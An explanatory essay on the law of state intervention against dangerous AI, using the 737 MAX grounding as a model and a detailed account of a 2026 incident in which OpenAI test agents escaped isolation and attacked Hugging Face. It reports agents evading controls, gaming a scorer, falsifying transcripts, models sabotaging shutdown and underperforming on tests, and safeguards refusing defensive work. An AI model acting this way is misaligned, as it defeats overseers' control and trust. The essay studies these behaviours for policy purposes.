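# State intervention against threats from advanced AI: legal grounds, limits and legitimacy

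## What it means for a state to act against an AI system

A state intervenes against an AI system when it restricts, stops, seizes or destroys the system, or compels the people who run it to do so. Governments have long grounded aircraft, closed chemical plants and suspended the permits of driverless taxis, but the practice is new for AI. In June 2026 the US government ordered the company Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, and the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress as a bill a month later. Most of the debate concerns frontier models and agents. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as web browsers, code and outside accounts.

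Which law applies, and whom an order can usefully address, depends first on what the government fears.

### Three kinds of threat

A system may escape the people responsible for it, which is usually called loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This excludes malfunctioning flight-control software, because it is not general-purpose. It also excludes a chatbot that helps a poisoner at the poisoner's request, which is dangerous but is doing what a human wants. The consequences need only be potentially catastrophic, so an official can apply the definition before a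 catastrophe happens.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets a stricter threshold, applying the term "loss of control" only once the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The choice of definition affects how an incident in July 2026 is classified. As Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), some 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to isolate from one another, set up a message board and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Oversight clearly failed, so the incident meets the RAND definition if one accepts that the consequences could have been catastrophic. Whether it meets the stricter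 definition is doubtful, because people stopped the agents. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has pointed out that the term already appears in a California statute, a US Senate bill and an EU code of practice, although policymakers share no working understanding of it.

The most worrying form of lost control for a government is resource accumulation, in which an AI system gains money, computing power, accounts, access or running copies that nobody authorised. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, uses as a reference, describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and becomes self-aware. A system with money and spare copies would be hard to stop even if it were not self-aware. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone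 detects the problem. Officials therefore have a reason to act early, when they have the least evidence. Somani and colleagues also find no clear threshold at which such an incident should set off an emergency response.

Misuse differs in that the model may work exactly as intended. The danger is that its abilities would let somebody break into a power grid, design a pathogen or do similar harm. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that AI is reducing the talent, materials and time needed to pose a serious threat, and they cite early signs that it could help small groups create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. In November 2025, they did not think that AI yet let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a society's survival, but they warned that this might reflect only the state of the technology at the time. A government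 worried about misuse will want to restrict who can use a model or require better safeguards. Neither helps much once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, and no government controls what foreign developers publish.

The remaining threat is that a rival state might use AI to gain decisive power, for instance through a breakthrough that left its opponents unable to respond to an attack. Generous and colleagues give the example of the Columbia-class submarine, part of the US nuclear deterrent. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. If AI compresses decades of research into a few years, an adversary could find a way to counter such a weapon faster than its owner could modify it. The three knew of no breakthrough that threatened US military superiority, but they were not much reassured,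 since a state that made one would keep it secret. Their warning calls for some caution because they work at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and recommend more research of the kind such laboratories do.

One model can pose more than one of these threats. A rival's military model could escape the rival's control, and a criminal could steal a model that its developer had guarded well. The distinction still matters because the type of threat determines whether a government has to change the conduct of the operator, the user or another state.

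### Why the order goes to people

A government cannot serve an order on an AI system. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which have neither. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) surveyed statutes, court cases and draft regulations, and found that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, the law holds a subject responsible, such as the owner of a dog or the maker of a faulty car.

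Courts do hear cases that name an object as the defendant, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). This procedure lets a court decide who may have goods whose owner is absent or unknown, and it does not imply that the goods did anything wrong. It might one day be useful against copies of a model on rented machines that no one admits to renting, but the judgment would still bind people with an interest in the machines and place no duty on the model.

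Utah passed a law in 2024 that denies AI legal personhood. Oklahoma legislator Cody Maynard proposed a similar bill, telling Public Radio Tulsa (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* describes a proposal for Kentucky's 2027 session. The main worry behind these bills is that companies or criminals will blame the AI. According to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), California has addressed that worry directly since January 2026 by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from pleading that it caused the harm autonomously.

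The law may not always treat AI systems as objects. Alexander and colleagues accept that status for the systems of 2025, but argue that the law might become more coherent if it recognised some future, sufficiently human-like systems as persons in their own right. For humans, this recognition brings rights to life and to due process, so an official who wanted to switch off such a system might have to justify the decision to the system as well as to its owner.

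For now, a state acts against an AI system through the people and organisations that control it. The developer holds the model and can withdraw access to it. The deployer, the business that puts the model into use, controls its accounts and permissions. Cloud and data-centre operators control the computing power and the network connection, and the owner of the hardware can unplug it. If the hardware is abroad, another state's authority limits what the intervening state can do. Perez observes that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it.

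A model on its own only produces output, which a conventional program has to turn into an action such as sending an email or making a payment. Someone who controls that program can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model produces. Perez prefers such controls to instructing the model, and cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial, and in a benchmark of more realistic ones the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%. Even after an agent has been cleanly stopped, tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent can still have effects.

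### From the facts to the end of the measure

A government intervention has a natural order. Officials establish the facts, find a legal power that fits them, choose a measure, carry it out, answer for it before whoever reviews it, and end it. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet, went through all these steps. The emergency order from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers most of them in two pages of the US government's official gazette (*Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*, 2019).

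A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On 13 March, new information from the wreckage and refined satellite data pointed to similarities between the two flights. The FAA considered the possibility of a shared cause enough to ground the aircraft while investigators worked, though it did not claim to know what the cause was.

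The agency relied on the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* for its legal power. This provision allows the head of the FAA to issue orders at once, with or without notice, if he or she believes an air safety emergency requires immediate action. The agency must then begin a proceeding immediately, so the ordinary procedure comes after the order.

The order banned 737 MAX flights by American operators anywhere and by anyone in US territory. Violators could lose their operating certificate or be fined, with a maximum of $13,333 per flight for an individual or small business. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. It had no expiry date, but the FAA undertook to rescind or modify it once the prohibitions were no longer necessary to meet the emergency. The FAA rescinded it on 18 November 2020, some twenty months after issuing it (FAA,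 2020). Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), the existing American fleet needed corrective work before flying again, and operators had to complete new pilot training.

Court review does not always settle a dispute. After the Deepwater Horizon oil blowout of 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. Perez reports that an appeals court held this was not contempt, because the first ruling covered only the measure it named.

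Perez judges that AI governance has no counterpart to the aviation sequence. The comparison also understates the difficulty of acting against an AI system. Every airliner has a registration number and a known operator, but an AI system may have neither, and shutting it down may lead to a copy being run elsewhere.

### Four ideas that govern the decision

Necessity requires that no less harmful measure would meet the threat. No repair could replace grounding the aircraft while the cause of the crashes was unknown, but grounding was no longer necessary once the FAA had approved a repair.

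Proportionality requires that a measure do no more harm than its aim justifies, although the exact test differs between bodies of law. The FAA, for example, let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. It also allowed permits for flights without passengers, to move aircraft for storage or repair.

Imminence concerns how soon the harm will come if nobody acts, and whether slower methods could still prevent it. Airlines were flying the 737 MAX every day, so another crash could have happened before the investigators finished. Imminence is harder to judge with an AI system, because harm may spread within minutes or build up through many small steps, none of them alarming.

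In a crisis, an emergency power lets officials act faster or go further than ordinary law allows. The FAA's power lets it act faster by postponing the usual procedure. China has begun to include AI in its emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

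### Two bodies of law, and a question beyond both

Domestic law governs what a state may do to people and property under its authority, while international law governs what states owe one another. The FAA could give orders to American airlines and anyone flying in American airspace, but it could not ground a Chinese airline's jet on a flight between two Chinese cities, which China's own regulator had done two days earlier. When the FAA lifted its ban, it relied on the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, to restrict foreign-registered aircraft whose home regulators did not require an equivalent level of safety.

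An act can be legal under domestic law but illegal under international law, or the reverse. If a parliament authorised its intelligence service by statute to sabotage a foreign data centre, the saboteurs would have a defence at home, but the other state's complaint under international law would be just as strong. Misuse of a model by a state's own residents is mostly a domestic matter, while a rival's AI programme is almost entirely an international one. A system that has escaped control can start as a domestic matter and become an international one as soon as it copies itself to a server abroad.

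An intervention can be legal without being legitimate, that is, without people having good reason to accept it as rightful. A government may hold the power it uses and follow every required step, yet hide its reasons or pursue a private grudge. It can also lose trust by acting late. The FAA acted within its powers in March 2019, but it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground the aircraft. Anthropic's complaint about the June 2026 order was largely about legitimacy. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was, in words Perez quotes, "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. But the order it received remains unpublished, whereas an airline that thought the FAA mistaken in 2019 could read the agency's findings, look up the statute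 and see which courts would hear its petition.

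## Deciding whether the threat justifies action as national security

A power's trigger is the set of facts that officials must find before they may use the power. The trigger for grounding the 737 MAX was an air safety emergency, and the head of the FAA needed only to believe that one existed. A power over AI systems also needs rules, set in advance, on what officials must show, whose judgement counts, and how sure that person must be.

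AI laws often leave companies to judge whether a system is dangerous. Under the EU's AI Act, a business that uses a high-risk system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, but it gets most of its information about the system from the provider. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only two risk triggers that work independently of the regulated firm. Korea's depends on imminent harm to life or body, and Vietnam's depends on the state's own finding of serious harm. Relying on developers makes some sense because they know their models best, but they also lose money when a model is suspended.

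How sure the decision-maker must be depends on the intervention. Lawyers distinguish reasonable grounds for suspicion, a finding that something is more likely than not, and clear and convincing evidence. Reasonable grounds may be enough for a two-day pause, because a government can remedy most of the harm if the pause was a mistake. Deleting a model is permanent, so it calls for much stronger proof.

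### Who knew what about the Hugging Face incident

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how little evidence a government may have when deciding whether to act. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, traces the first signs to May. Agents in training that could not finish their tasks without outside files began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and at about that time an internal team noticed such behaviour. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders connected it to a test of hacking ability, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

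On 5 July, after the software store crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, made repairs and resumed its tests on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

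For the next week, neither company knew that OpenAI's model had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI system and told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Another internal alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its model's role the next day, and it told the public on 21 July. The White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

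Until 20 July, law enforcement had a report of a crime but no one a court or agency could order to stop. Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI reported that the model family's workloads were shut down by 23 July, and it halted all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had found still running.

The outside investigation was short and narrow. OpenAI admitted three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to its premises for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although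 their written reasoning showed they recognised it as unethical. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. The falsifications were small, but they are a reason for officials not to treat a system's logs as proof.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts but could redact their report, and their remit excluded the warning signs in May and the company's own response. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for much deeper access in future cases, including the ability to run the models involved and interview staff. Congress got less than the researchers did, and the Office of Rep. Casar complained in a letter that OpenAI answered questions without releasing the logs he had asked for.

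California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a subpoena to use, and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are losses of control that the company itself reported, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI told CBS News that every major laboratory faces the problem. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, "with the benefit of hindsight". But the seriousness of the 5 July discovery seems to have been clear at the time, because responders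 could already see that agents had taken over a system from which they were only supposed to download.

### Four kinds of trigger

A law could have allowed intervention at several points in this story, depending on the facts it asked for.

Harm already done is the easiest trigger to prove and the hardest to abuse, because officials can point to a victim. But acting on it comes too late when a catastrophe is over before anyone can respond. Perez finds that courts and agencies can usually stop a system once the harm is visible, but do badly with very fast disasters and with small harms that add up. Visible harm does not guarantee a response, since nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analysed. The AI Kill Switch Act would also allow an order only after one of its listed "covered incidents" has occurred.

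Dangerous conduct means that a system evades its controls, deceives its developer or resists shutdown. This trigger can let a state act before anyone is harmed, and OpenAI's agents would have met it in May. It doesn't cover misuse, because the model may simply be obeying its user. It may also apply to nearly every developer. Perez cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat, so an official who could act on any misconduct could act against any leading developer. A very capable system might misbehave only when it expected nobody to notice, in which case an absence of incidents would be poor evidence of safety.

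A trigger based on measured capability depends on what a model can do in tests, regardless of what it has done so far. It suits misuse because the state can act before a criminal gets access. But developers design most of the tests, and some models can deliberately underperform in them. A high score is also weak evidence of how dangerous a model is in use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. Hacking skill also helps defenders find flaws. Testing for it is itself risky, since the agents attacked Hugging Face during a capability test that OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off.

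Resource accumulation is the best trigger for catching an escaped system while people can still stop it. Generous and colleagues cite research suggesting that models could copy themselves out of a developer's systems and rent cloud computers. Banks and cloud companies might notice such activity even if the developer did not. But an agent running a legitimate business also holds money and opens accounts, so distinguishing it from an escaped system depends on knowing what its owner authorised. The trigger would also miss a single destructive act that needed few resources, such as helping someone design a pathogen.

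| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | When the Hugging Face facts met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already done | Proven damage | Sudden catastrophe; small harms that add up | 11 July, though OpenAI did not know until 20 July |
| Dangerous conduct | Evasion and deception before damage | Misuse of an obedient model; hidden misconduct | Late May |
| Measured capability | Danger before release or misuse | Deliberate underperformance; the effect of safeguards | Unclear, since the test itself led to the attack |
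| Resource accumulation | An escape in progress | A single act that needs few resources | Late June; responders found it on 5 July |

Even a well-drafted trigger would have achieved little in May or June, because the government did not know what OpenAI's staff had seen. A power to intervene is therefore of little use without a duty to report. It also makes sense to attach different measures to different triggers. High capability could justify testing and security requirements, while unauthorised accumulation could justify an immediate short halt.

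### When acting is worth the cost

Once officials have some evidence, they need a way to weigh it. The standard method compares the expected loss with and without the measure. Let *p* be the probability that the harm will happen if nobody acts, *L* the size of the loss, *C* the cost of acting, and *e* the measure's effectiveness, meaning the fraction of the expected loss that it removes. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting costs *C* and leaves a remaining expected loss of *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Acting is cheaper when

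*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

In a hypothetical case, halting a model would cost $200 million in lost business and interrupted services. The government fears a cyberattack that would cause $50 billion of damage, and a halt would have an even chance of preventing it, so *e* is one half. The threshold is $200 million divided by $25 billion (half of $50 billion), or 0.8%. An official should therefore act if they put the risk at 2%, but not if they put it at 0.5%.

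The rule helps expose weak measures. If copies of the model were already running abroad and a domestic halt would remove only 5% of the expected loss, the threshold would rise tenfold, to 8%. It would rise by the same amount if the halt actually cost $2 billion because hospitals and banks depended on the model.

The threshold depends heavily on the official's estimate of the loss, *L*. If the estimate is $50 trillion instead of $50 billion, the threshold drops to one chance in 125,000. If the official fears human extinction and treats that loss as infinite, the threshold falls to zero, and any rumour justifies any measure. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed robber promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. When the threshold is zero, the rule can't help officials choose between measures. Bombing a data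 centre also carries a small chance of an enormous loss, because it might start a war between nuclear powers, so the rule would justify both bombing and restraint.

An evidence requirement prevents officials from acting on rumour alone. They must point to facts about the particular system that someone independent could check, even if the loss they fear is limitless.

Imminence matters because the simple rule compares acting now with never acting, and officials can usually wait and learn more. Suppose that the risk in the example is 1%. Halting the model at once is worth $50 million on average: an expected saving of $250 million, less the cost of $200 million. Now suppose that a free week-long test would reveal for certain whether the threat was real, and that a real attack would have a 10% chance of coming during that week. Waiting is then worth about $223 million, because the government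 would pay for a halt only if it needed one. With these numbers, waiting remains the better choice unless a real attack would have roughly an 80% chance of arriving before the test ended. Real tests are neither free nor certain, which lowers the value of waiting, but the principle holds. (The international law on using force has its own, stricter version of imminence.)

### Precaution and its critics

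For some threats, conclusive proof may come only with the catastrophe itself. Small island states made this point in the 1991 climate negotiations, when Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said of such proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. It starts from the precautionary principle. In its best-known form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, the principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

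The weak version of the precautionary principle permits a government to act under uncertainty. Stronger versions require it to act, or require the developer to prove that a product is safe. Druzin and colleagues favour putting the burden of proof on AI developers because developers hold most of the information. They acknowledge that shifting the burden lacks sufficient international support, and that the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to read such a shift into a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay. They also argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI's risk to human survival. That claim is contestable, since a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law.

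Critics object that precaution means giving up nearly certain benefits to avoid a speculative harm. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, would postpone regulation of AI's existential risk until regulators know more, which is reasonable if the knowledge will arrive in time. Cass Sunstein, another American legal scholar, has a deeper objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, restrictions meant to prevent hacking slowed the response to an attack. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used a Chinese model on its own machines instead.

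Sunstein does, however, support some precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he calls the weak version of the precautionary principle sensible and accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments choose the least costly means. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends paying for an "option" when a harm may be irreversible, which means spending something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Applied to AI, this favours a short halt, preserved records and a tested means of shutdown over either destroying a model or waiting. He also observes, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), that politicians tend to delay precautions when the costs fall today and the benefits come much later.

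Precaution still does not justify acting on a rumour. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied the duty of precaution to "plausible indications of potential risks". This is a low standard, but it still requires someone to produce the indications. Most of the precautionary argument also concerns general rules for developers, so an official who wants to halt one company's model still needs a reason to single it out.

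### What the label "national security" changes

A government can treat the same facts as a safety fault, a crime or a threat to national security. Treating them as a security threat usually brings four legal advantages. Judges tend to defer to the executive's assessment of the threat. Officials can classify their evidence, so a company may have to answer a case it cannot fully see. Security statutes often let officials act before a hearing. Officials may also be exempt from ordinary procedure. For example, US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions.

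Some secrecy is justified, because a public explanation of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. But combining secrecy with judicial deference is dangerous, because judges then rely most heavily on officials' claims when outsiders are least able to check them. A government also does not always need to invoke national security to act quickly, as the grounding of the 737 MAX showed.

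The US government has so far disclosed little about how it judges AI models. It published no specific finding about national security with its June 2026 order against Anthropic. In August the administration said it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release, but Fortune (2026) reported that it did not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. In a letter quoted by CyberScoop, a group of senators warned that customers might come to believe that a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off American models.

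Whether the Hugging Face incident was a matter of national security depends on what one thinks could have happened next. The intruders reached some internal data and credentials, and the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. On those facts alone, it was a serious computer crime. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital, and the case for treating the incident as a security threat rests on such projections. In the decision rule, imagined losses like these can grow without limit, so a claim of national security needs at least as much evidence as any other ground for acting.

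In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this way of presenting an issue securitisation. A speaker, usually an official, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its survival and claims the right to take extraordinary measures. The declaration succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. An issue can be securitised whether or not the danger is real. The three generally regard securitisation as a failure of ordinary politics because it cuts short debate about what to do, and they prefer to return issues to normal procedures where possible.

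Both moves appear in the debate over AI. Generous and colleagues argue that a powerful rogue AI could be a new class of threat actor that might be impossible to deter and for which defence planners have no doctrine. Bonta, by contrast, dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and sued OpenAI under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, blaming the attack on the company's internal culture. His approach lets OpenAI contest the facts in an ordinary court, but he filed the lawsuit four months after the attack, so it could not have stopped the attack while it was happening.

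The theory is better at explaining how an issue becomes a security matter than at helping officials decide when to make it one. Rita Floyd addresses that decision in *The Morality of Security* (2019). She would allow securitisation only against an objective threat to survival, and only if the expected good outweighs the expected harm. Judged by the damage it did, the break-in at Hugging Face would not meet these conditions, though an escaped system that was copying itself and gaining control of a power grid might.

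## Finding a legal power in laws already in force

Officials who conclude that a threat justifies action still need a law that lets them act. Congress has not yet given the president a specific power to shut down an AI system, so government lawyers have to search statutes written for wars, sanctions, radio and hacking. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, searched existing law in 2024 for ways to track and license frontier models. Its *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* rated the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers among the most promising, but concluded that existing law could not support a full licensing system. Since then, the executive order that made developers report their safety tests has been revoked, the Supreme Court has narrowed the emergency economic powers, and the government has used export controls to take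 two models offline.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards the needs of defence. Title I, which contains its strongest powers, lets the president put a government order ahead of a company's other orders, make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The president, or one of six agencies acting for him, need only consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control the distribution of a material across the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. An order can take effect without a hearing, and anyone who wilfully disobeys it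 risks a year in prison.

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, an AI developer. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with a 24 February meeting, that officials gave the company until that Friday to accept their terms, or they might invoke the DPA and use the software anyway.

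In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains that the legality of an order under the Act depends on whether the government wants a product the company already makes. An order to serve the Pentagon before other Claude customers would be routine, but one to remove the contractual limits on how the Pentagon uses Claude is harder to classify. Anthropic could say that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, and federal regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. The government could answer that the model is the same and only the terms differ, and that the Act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that wording arguably favours the government.

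Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look much more like demanding a new product. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. But the FBI was relying on a weaker statute, and the DPA expressly allows some compulsion. No court had to decide the question, because Lawfare reported that by the Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat in favour of a supply-chain risk designation.

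An official who fears a model would want more restrictions on it, not fewer as Hegseth did. LawAI described two ways to use Title I of the DPA to restrict AI development. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or order other developers to prioritize work that did not involve dangerous models. LawAI called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law and thought it unlikely. Critics of the Biden administration's AI policy had already objected that the DPA is about production, not restriction. LawAI found that argument legally dubious, but the policy in question only required companies to submit reports, and the objection is much stronger against an order to stop work.

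Those reports relied on section 705 in Title VII, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". It may be the most useful part of the DPA for a government that lacks facts. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report on their training, their security and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. A president could make similar demands again, and such demands might have revealed in June 2026 what OpenAI's staff knew about their agents. Continuous reporting would still be unusual, because the Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to peacetime surveys as an intrusion on the owners and workers of American businesses.

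Most of the Defense Production Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. An amendment in a stopgap budget moved the date from 30 September (Congressional Record, 1 September 2026). Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26* reports that Representative Joe Courtney expects another stopgap to run into March, and that stopgap could extend the Act again.

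A few provisions would survive a lapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements they make with the president's approval. President Trump invoked it in June 2026 to get arms makers to work together on munitions, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported. LawAI suggested that AI developers could use it to agree on a joint pause, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of prosecution as a cartel. The agreement would bind only the developers that signed it.

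Congress may also narrow the DPA. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew it until 2031 but confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with one possible 180-day extension. Under such a law, Hegseth would have needed a declared emergency to carry out his threat.

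### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most American sanctions. Only the president can invoke it, and to do so he must declare a national emergency and identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then freeze property in which a foreign country or citizen has any interest, and regulate or prohibit dealings in it. Such an order can bind banks and companies the same day, and a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

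President Trump also used IEEPA to impose tariffs, but on 20 February the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act does not authorise them. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of the nine justices, reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The act lists nine things the president may do, from investigating a transaction to prohibiting it. Each lets the president sanction foreigners or control Americans who trade with them, and none raises revenue.

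The ruling therefore leaves in place the powers most relevant to AI. The president could still forbid American cloud companies from renting computers to a foreign developer whose model threatened the country, but he could not impose a levy on the rentals.

A part of Roberts's opinion that only two other justices joined could matter more for AI. It relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress for a step of extraordinary economic or political significance, and it made no exception for emergency statutes. That part is not binding precedent because three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. But Roberts found it telling that no president had imposed tariffs under IEEPA in almost fifty years, and a president who tried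 to license American AI developers under the act would face the same objection.

A more basic obstacle is that the threat must have a substantial foreign source. The attack on Hugging Face started inside an American company, so the president would have struggled to find one. The requirement of a foreign interest is easier to meet. Foreign customers hold an interest in their contracts with an American developer, so the president might be able to restrict those contracts while leaving the developer's domestic business alone.

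IEEPA also bars the president from restricting trade in information and informational materials. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on that exception to block restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. A foreign developer could argue that the exception covers a chatbot's answers, or even the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. The argument is stronger for the answers, because people read them, than for the weights, which are useful mainly for running the model.

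### Closing down communications

If the government cannot stop an AI system, it might try to cut off its communications. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations, or have a government department take them over, once he has proclaimed that there is a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. He may close wire communication facilities only if he has proclaimed that there is a war or a threat of war. The government must compensate owners whose equipment it takes over.

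The distinction between radio and wire made sense in the 1930s but suits AI badly. Data centres depend mainly on fibre-optic cables, which are closer to wires than to radio. In a peacetime emergency the president could therefore close mobile phone masts and satellite links, but probably not the cables through which an escaped system was copying itself. LawAI ranked this law among the less promising ones. Even in wartime it would be a crude tool, because a wide shutdown would also cut off hospitals, banks and the engineers trying to contain the system. Disconnecting one data centre would do much less harm, but officials would have to know which one to disconnect.

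### Using computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, or to intentionally damage one with harmful code. The FBI can investigate as soon as somebody reports an intrusion, without anyone declaring an emergency. The act fits misuse well, because a person who tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers is as guilty as one who does it by hand.

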